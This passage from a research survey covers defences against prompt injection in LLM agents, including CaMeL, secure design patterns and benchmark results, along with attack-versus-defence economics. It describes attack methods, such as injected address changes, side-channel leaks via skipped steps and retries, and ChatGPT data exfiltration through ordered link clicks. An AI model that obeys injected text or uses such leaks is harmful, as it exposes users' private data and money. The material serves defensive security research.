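An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It passes the notes to the quarantined model and accepts only an email address in reply to the first question. Suppose an attacker has added a sentence to the notes telling the assistant to forward every file to eve@example.com. The quarantined model has no tools, so it cannot forward anything. The privileged model never reads the sentence, so the sentence cannot add a step to the program.

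But the attacker could instead write that Bob's address has changed to eve@example.com. The quarantined model might then return Eve's address, and the unchanged program would send her the document. Willison's original design had no defence against this.

CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address's tag identifies the notes as its source, and the document's tag lists the people who have access to it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.

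Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call's arguments and their tags. A policy for email might require that the address come from the user's trusted contacts, or that its owner already have access to the attachment. Eve meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it. If Bob meets neither condition, the user has to approve his address too, because the tags show only that an address came from the notes, not whether it is genuine.

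*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs that, in simplified agents of this kind, an injection cannot add a tool call once the plan is fixed and can only make an answer wrong. Like a certificate for an image classifier, the guarantee does not depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the injection does not help the attacker.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

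When Nasr and colleagues tested an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro agent on AgentDojo, it completed 74 per cent of users' tasks, but their adaptive search found a successful attack in every scenario. CaMeL is far more secure but less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which CaMeL resisted all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59.

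*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences with no defence on five models. The attacker revised each injection over six rounds and learned only whether it had worked. It succeeded in 52.4 per cent of cases against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models.

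Much of that cost comes from the policies, according to tests in *The LLMbda Calculus* by Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026). They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with its policies on and off. Even with the policies off, the agent has some defence because it plans before it reads anything untrusted. The table also includes Randori, an agent they built. CaMeL's attack totals cover only the runs that finished.

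| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

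Planning in advance stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or a file that no sensible program for the user's task would include. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. However, AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, and an attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on changing values such as Bob's address, which only the policies can stop. The results with policies off therefore probably overstate that setting's safety.

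Randori keeps more of its usefulness by letting the planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data before that data can influence it. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited these approvals. The user had asked it to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

All three research groups had rival designs, and *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, so their figures may understate what CaMeL can do. But all three groups agree that CaMeL's security makes it much less useful. *ToolFence* (2026), which also proposes a rival design, reports that CaMeL is much slower than simple filters because it writes long programs.

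Less restrictive designs may offer some users a better trade-off. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent, which limits an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Their adaptive attack still succeeded against it in 7.7 per cent of cases on GPT-4o-mini, far below 52.4 per cent.

### What still gets through

Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, since he struggles with similar rules after two decades in application security. If the policies are too strict, the system asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

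A policy can also block a task late. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan to investigate a security alert and then disconnect the affected computer. If disconnecting it requires an approval that the plan omits, CaMeL detects the omission only after the whole investigation has run. The paper's extension of CaMeL checks the program against such rules before running it and gives the planning model feedback on what to correct.

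Altered content can mislead the user even if every policy works. An injection in a calendar cannot redirect an email addressed to the user's boss, but it can change the schedule in the email. The risk is greater when users leave more of a task to outside text. Ma and colleagues found that a fixed attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the user asked it to follow whatever instructions a document contained, such as every item on an online to-do list. For more specific requests, the rates were 63.9 and 43.3 per cent.

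Such requests also undermine advance planning. When a user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions exactly, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. With the policies off, this put the attacker back in control.

Private information can leak too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer piece of text. They also found a subtler leak, in which a program reveals a secret through a step it skips. Suppose a program starts with two values, A and B, both true and neither secret:

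- If the user's bank balance exceeds £10,000, it sets A to false.
- If A is still true, it sets B to false.
- If B is still true, it emails a stranger.

If the balance is high, A becomes false and gets a "secret" tag. The program then skips the second step, so B stays true and untagged, and the policy allows the email. If the balance is low, B becomes false and no email goes out. The stranger therefore learns whether the balance is above £10,000.

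CaMeL also retries when a program fails, and the retry code is outside the part that tracks secrets. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so a series of retries could reveal the secret one yes-or-no answer at a time. Fourteen answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. Both leaks are gaps in the guarantee rather than ready-made attacks, because an attacker who can write only in the meeting notes cannot put these steps into the program. Garby and colleagues closed both leaks in their own system and verified its information tracking with machine-checked proofs.

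### Several agents, or a whole screen

Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a messaging agent. All three ran CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and it ended up in the summary. The coordinator never read the instruction, but its program inserted the summary into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

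The proposed remedy sends the request and the untrusted data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query keeps a command separate from its data. On a set of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and 0.0 per cent with the new method. Individual protection stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, but it failed against an attack designed to exploit the handover between agents.

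Planning is harder for agents that click and type on a screen, because the planning model cannot know in advance what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write programs with many alternative branches. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of leading models' performance on a standard set of computer tasks.

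An attacker could still choose among the branches of the agent's plan. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dismissing such notices. Policies are also hard to write for agents that click on a screen. A rule about email can check the recipient, but a click at a certain point on the screen could dismiss a notice or delete a file.

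### Simpler patterns

Many applications need much less flexibility than CaMeL offers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
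|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about that document wrong |
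| Two models | A privileged model handles values that only a quarantined model has read | Change those values |
| Code, then execute | The privileged model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's prompt into a database query, for example, then deletes the prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the query |

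Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In a map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could write a file that tricks the model into answering yes, but a fake invoice would have the same effect, and the malicious file cannot make the assistant send other files.

The simplest pattern that can handle the task is usually the safest. A customer-service chatbot may only need to link to the customer's last order or open the right settings page, so it can use an action selector. A programming assistant has to read unfamiliar code and act on it, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the two-model pattern. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable security guarantees.

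### Adoption and attacks in 2026

Most safeguards in popular products are weaker than these. ITmedia's *ChatGPTやClaudeが知らぬ間に操られる「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の脅威* reports that vendors generally rely on a person to check what the agent is about to do. For example, ChatGPT warns users before it opens an unverified web address, and the code editor VS Code asks for confirmation before fetching an unknown one.

OpenAI has also restricted ChatGPT's actions, with mixed results. Researchers at the security firm Radware found that a malicious email could make ChatGPT add private data to the end of a web address and open the link, sending the data to an attacker's server. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open only links it had been given, without changes. However, private data could still determine which of those links ChatGPT opened. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal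 Data* describes how one of the researchers, Zvika Babo, used this to get round the rule. He supplied a separate link for each letter and digit, and an injected instruction made ChatGPT spell out the data by opening the matching links in order. OpenAI fixed the problem in December 2025.

Attackers outside research are trying injections too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports on ten that the security firm Forcepoint found on live web pages. One contained a PayPal link and instructions for completing a $5,000 payment. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that another firm, Zscaler, found hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These discoveries don't show how often such attacks succeed. An agent that can only summarise pages could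 not make any of these payments.

The same month, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026). The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes an attack that gives agents false data rather than instructions. In one case, a product review copied the identifier of a real button, so an agent trying to click "Read More" clicked "Buy Now". Claude in Chrome asks for permission before it clicks, but the request does not specify which button. In another case, a comment on the code-sharing site GitHub appeared to come from a project's maintainer, and coding assistants proposed running the command it contained. Fixing the agent's plan in advance would not by itself prevent such attacks, because the agent is still carrying out the user's task.

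### When the harm is in the answer

Limiting an agent's permissions protects what it can act on and the private data it can reach, but gives little protection against harmful text in its output. For example, a prompt injection could make the agent put a false telephone number for the user's bank in a summary. The agent would have taken no forbidden action, and the harm would come when the user called the number.

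These designs protect even less against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's threat model treats the user's prompt as trusted. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, there is no outside text to quarantine and no email or payment for a policy to block. The plan's single step is to write the answer, and only the model's training or a guard classifier can prevent that.

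## What attack and defence cost each side

Few of the defences described so far stop every attack, and the strictest ones make a system much less useful. A defender therefore has to weigh a defence's drawbacks against how much it hinders attackers. Researchers have modelled this problem as a game between attacker and defender since the field's first papers.

### The spam filter as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) assigns a cost to each change a spammer makes to a message and a gain to each message that gets through. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost change that beats the filter, and makes it only if it costs less than the gain. In the simple filter with word weights, a spammer could get a message through by adding two ordinary words. Suppose each added word costs 1 unit, because it dilutes the sales pitch, and a delivered message is worth 3. Two words cost 2,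 so the spammer adds them. If the owner retrains the filter so that getting through takes four added words, the cost rises to 4 and the spammer gives up, even though adding them would still work.

The defender in this model predicts the disguise and adjusts the filter. Suppose 100 honest messages a day contain "free", "winner" and two ordinary words, as do 5 undisguised spam messages. If spammers disguise another 300 messages to match, 305 of the 405 are spam, and the filter should start blocking them all, including the 100 honest ones. Dalvi and colleagues modelled only one exchange, in which the spammer responds to the original filter and the defender responds to the spammer.

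Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had the defender move first and the spammer respond to the filter actually in use. The defender chooses the filter settings w that minimise

L(w, a(w)),

where a(w) is the spammer's best response to those settings and L is the defender's loss. Suppose one filter catches 98 per cent of today's spam but only 50 per cent once spammers have adapted to it, while another catches 92 per cent today and 80 per cent afterwards. A test on today's spam favours the first, but a defender who thinks one move ahead picks the second.

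Adversarial training follows the same order of moves, but it assumes the attacker wants only to make the model as wrong as possible. Brückner and Scheffer allow the two sides to have different goals, which suits spam better, since a spammer wants sales and doesn't care about the filter's error rate. But the defender has to estimate the spammer's costs and gains and list the changes the spammer could make. The solution may be badly wrong if the spammer makes a change that isn't on the list, such as putting the text inside a picture.

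### Probability, value and cost

An attack is profitable only when its chance of success times the value of success exceeds its cost, so a defender can lower the chance, lower the value or raise the cost. Suppose an attacker plants instructions on web pages that tell shopping agents to buy a worthless $50 voucher. If the attack works on 2 per cent of the agents that read it, the attacker takes in an average of $1 per agent, and reaching each agent costs 50 cents.

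| What the defender does | Chance of success | Value | Cost per attempt | Average profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Trains the agent better or adds a filter | 0.8% | $50 | $0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Limits purchases to $20 | 2% | $20 | $0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gets malicious pages taken down quickly | 2% | $50 | $1.10 | −$0.10 |

Several smaller improvements can together achieve the same result. If each attempt costs 65 cents and has a 1.6 per cent chance of success, and a success yields no more than $40, the attacker loses at least one cent per attempt on average.

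Fast repair instead limits how often an attacker can use a method. If an attack cost $50,000 to develop and earns 50 cents a day from each of 2,000 agents, the attacker needs 50 days to break even. If the defender fixes the flaw after 20 days, the attacker loses $30,000 and may be less willing to develop another attack.

This reasoning applies to attackers who want money. A spy service or a terrorist group may value one success so highly that no realistic change in the odds or the price would deter it. Such attackers might still fail because they lack the skill or run out of time.

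### How long a hole stays open

Suppose attackers need F days on average to find a new hole, and the defender then needs D days to notice and close it. If attackers start looking for the next hole only when they lose the last one, each cycle lasts F + D days, and a hole is open for a share

D / (F + D)

of the time. (The earlier example with a new technique every 30 days assumed that attackers keep searching while a hole is open.) The numbers below are only an illustration.

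| Days to find a hole | Days to notice and close it | Share of time with an open hole |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 9% |
| 30 | 15 | 33% |
| 30 | 60 | 67% |
| 300 | 60 | 17% |
| 600 | 60 | 9% |

To do as well as a defender who responds in three days, one who takes 60 days needs a system that is 20 times harder to break. Hardening a system can therefore help little unless the defender also responds faster. UK AISI's experts broke one model in about ten minutes and another in about seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. If a team of that skill worked around the clock and the company took three days to close each hole, the first model would have an open hole 99.8 per cent of the time and the second 91 per cent.

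Having more attackers shortens the search. If ten groups work separately and each makes discoveries at random, taking 300 days on average, the first group succeeds after about 30 days. The formula also leaves out attackers who keep several holes in reserve, and repairs that block only the reported version of an attack. Both would keep the system vulnerable for longer.

### Computing power on each side

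Both sides can also buy computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examines which side benefits more from it. The study used language models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. The main attack searched for ten tokens to add to the end of a text so that the model would misjudge it.

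Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, one model was easier to attack than another model one-fiftieth its size.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90 per cent to under 20 after five rounds of training, each with 200 new attacks. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

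The researchers then measured how much computing an attacker needs to succeed on 2 per cent of texts as the defender trains for longer. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly

attack computing = k × (training computing)ˢ, with s below 1.

If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides double their spending, the attacker gains. However, the attacker had to spend more against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, a large enough model could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. Nobody has shown that it continues, and the models they tested were far smaller than today's leading ones.

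The exponent describes the effect of extra computing, not the total each side uses. In the spam tests, an attack that needed a millionth of the computing used for the model's original training succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used ten times as much computing, the same attack succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. The defender does that training once to protect every message, whereas this attacker has to search again for each one. An attacker who finds a string that works on many messages avoids that repeated search.

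The defender also has to anticipate which attack will be used. Training against attack text added at the end of an input gave larger models good protection against text inserted a little earlier, but no model reliably resisted text placed at the beginning.

### Paying for longer reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can let them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this as a defence on two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the attacks' success rate often fell as the models reasoned for longer, in many cases towards zero. The models had no special training against these attacks.

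Most of the tasks had unambiguous rules, which a model can apply more carefully when it reasons for longer. In one, the model had to solve a sum and ignore any text between two markers, and the attacker used that text to try to make it answer 42. In another, it looked up an answer on a web page that contained instructions to write "COMPROMISED". Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information, because attackers could word them so that it was unclear whether an answer broke the rules.

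Longer reasoning also costs money on every request, malicious or not. If it adds half a cent to each of 10 million requests a day, the company pays an extra $50,000 a day. If 100 of those requests are malicious, the company spends $500 for each malicious request. It may still find this worthwhile, since longer reasoning generally improves ordinary answers too.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later found similar benefits in smaller open models, but the effect reversed when the attacker could read the reasoning, because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something it should keep hidden. If each of 1,000 steps had a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a secret, the model would reveal it 63 per cent of the time.

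*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust. A developer might therefore do better to train a model on attacks before using more compute for longer reasoning.

### Two competitions with paid attackers

Public competitions give a rough idea of how much effort people need to break current agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the security firm Gray Swan ran with UK AISI in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make agents in 44 simulated jobs break rules they had been given, for example by getting an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a smaller follow-up that tested prompt injections. Most attacks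 in the follow-up also had to leave no sign of tampering in the agent's final reply.

| | 2025 competition | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | About 29 | About 31 |
| Prize fund | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

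A few dollars per success understates the price of an attack, because most participants' time went unpaid. In the follow-up, attackers also had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation before writing the injection and knowing exactly which action they had to trigger. The models ran without the filters that companies often put around them. In their own competition, Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, but that prize also paid for refining an attack after somebody had found one.

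The agents differed much more than these averages suggest. In the follow-up, 8.5 per cent of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and against Claude in 13 of them. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

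The follow-up fits UK AISI's earlier finding that capability accounts for little of the difference in robustness. The correlation between a model's score on a set of difficult science questions and its attack success rate was −0.31, which means capability accounts for about 9.6 per cent of the variation in success rates. With only 13 models, a correlation at least this large would appear by chance about 30 per cent of the time if the two were unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science questions, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than capability. If so, companies can't expect their agents to become secure just because models become more capable.

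The 2025 competition also produced little evidence that longer reasoning works as a general defence. Turning reasoning on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to attack, but extra reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. In the follow-up, known attacks succeeded in 30 per cent of trials against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35 per cent without it.

Attackers can save effort by reusing attacks, especially those that work on a strong target. The follow-up's organisers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest target, and replayed them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks collected on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One participant wrote a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and with small changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine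 models.

### AI systems that attack defences

Breaking a published defence has usually taken an expert days or weeks of reading and programming. If a language model could do this work, attackers would need much less time and skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one can. An agent receives a paper about an image defence and the accompanying code, and has to produce adversarial images that beat the defence. The test includes 51 implementations of defences from research and 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to attack them.

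An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 75 per cent of the course exercises but broke only 13 per cent of the research defences. The agent that broke the most research defences, 21 per cent, solved 54 per cent of the exercises. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from the research code, which was messy and poorly documented. Even after several hours, the researchers could not run most of the published code they tried. Giving an agent the paper that explained how to break a defence didn't help much.

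These results are for models from early 2025 and are probably far too low for current ones. According to UK AISI, the best models could complete fewer than 5 per cent of its hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40 per cent by mid-2025. Newer evidence concerns attacks on language models. In the 2026 contests run by Jain and colleagues, for example, commercial models attacked one another. The attackers did better over repeated rounds, but they faced simple set-ups in invented scenarios, so this is weaker evidence about systems with several layers of protection.

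Defenders can also automate attacks to test their own systems, as OpenAI did when it trained a model to attack its browser agent. Automation could shorten both the search for a hole and the repair. But a company that automates its testing and still needs weeks to approve a change would fall behind if attackers' searches sped up. Attackers may benefit from automation sooner because they don't have to check that their changes leave honest users unharmed.

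### How spam became bearable

Such a contest can go on for decades without either side winning, as it has with email spam. In 2004 Bill Gates predicted that spam would end within two years. Spammers still send enormous amounts of it, but most people with a good email provider see little.

Filters made spam much less profitable. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) took over part of a network of infected computers that was sending spam and redirected some of its advertisements to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or about $8 per million messages. The campaign could make a profit only if sending a million messages cost less than that. Filters were only part of the reason for the low return, since most people who received the messages ignored them.

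Even when defenders keep pace with attackers, the contest can cost them far more than it earns the attackers. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. By that estimate, society lost about $100 for each dollar they took in.

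Email defenders have several advantages. A large provider sees the same campaign arrive in many inboxes, and its users label the filter's mistakes by pressing a button. A spammer needs to reach millions of people to make a sale, which gives the provider many chances to notice. Each missed message usually does little harm, so the provider can learn from its errors. Phishing and malicious attachments are more dangerous, because a single message may be enough to cause serious harm.

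CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that hardening a malware detector against deception can make it worse at recognising new malware. CSET recommends using several different systems, including some without machine learning, and limiting how much damage any one failure can do.

### When one success is too many

Suppose a filter misses one attack in 1,000. Someone who gets 100 spam messages a day would see one about every ten days and hardly mind. But if 100 people a year asked a chatbot for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, the chance of the same filter letting at least one request through would be about 10 per cent in a year and 63 per cent over ten years. These figures assume that each person tries once, and people who kept trying and learned from each refusal would be more likely to succeed.

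Someone who gets an answer still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to build such a weapon, so a disaster is much less likely than a jailbreak. But the methods that made spam bearable work badly here, because they rely on learning from millions of mistakes. A company has to avoid even the first serious mistake, since fixing the flaw afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

A safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful if it delays access to a dangerous ability. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when such an ability first appears in a few leading models and when it spreads to almost everyone. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments and companies should use this time to prepare, since they probably can't stop the spread. They might repair vulnerable software or improve the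 screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Strong safeguards on a closed model help to delay misuse of a new ability until openly released models catch up. Without them, anyone with an account could use the ability on the day of release. Once an open model has the same ability, people can remove that model's safeguards, and the closed model's safeguards no longer add much protection. UK AISI, citing outside data, put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months in late 2025.

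Suppose the gap is six months and the protections society needs take ten months to build. Even perfect safeguards on the closed model would leave society exposed for four months. If attackers found and shared a lasting jailbreak after one month, the exposure would grow to nine months. If the protections took only five months to build, perfect safeguards would prevent any exposure.

A buffer is worth more in fields where defenders can act quickly. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, and Anthropic gave trusted partners early access to Mythos 5 for this kind of work. Vaccines and new laboratory rules usually take longer than eight months. The buffer has no value if nobody uses it, and developers may struggle to tell when it starts, because a model can have an ability that its testers have not yet found.

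### What researchers get credit for

Defenders also depend on research, but researchers may have stronger reasons to work on attacks. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a separate set of 15 surveys, the average ratio of attack to defence papers was 2.15 to 1.

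The imbalance was largest at security conferences, which published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers. AI conferences were close to even overall, and some leading ones, including NeurIPS and ICML, published more defence papers than attack papers.

The ratio of attack to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review, about black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another, about certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting every citation in the 16 reviews, duplicates included, gives a ratio of 1.40. Removing the black-box review lowers it to 1.10, and removing the certified-robustness review raises it to 1.92. The data support the claim that attack papers are more common in this sample, but they are weak evidence of the size of the imbalance in the whole field.

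Zhang's explanation of why defence research is harder to publish is more persuasive than the count. A researcher can publish an attack after showing it works once, under favourable conditions. Someone proposing a defence has to show that it resists many attacks, including ones designed against it, without making the system slow or inaccurate. Another researcher may still break the defence a year later. Companies also keep many of their defences private, so the published record probably makes defence look weaker than it is.

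More defence papers would not necessarily help. Zaremba and colleagues quote a 2024 talk in which Carlini said of his field that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". That is harsher than the CIFAR-10 record supports, but many of those papers proposed defences that other researchers soon broke. Without those attacks, companies might have relied on the broken designs.

Zhang accepts that attack research is necessary but considers the objection that the real shortage is in work that turns known defences into usable products. For example, a laboratory with fairly accessible equipment can sometimes steal a neural network by measuring the power use or radiation of the chip that runs it. Preventing this may require a redesigned chip. The attack makes a good academic paper, but much of the defence work falls to a manufacturer's engineers, who may never publish it.
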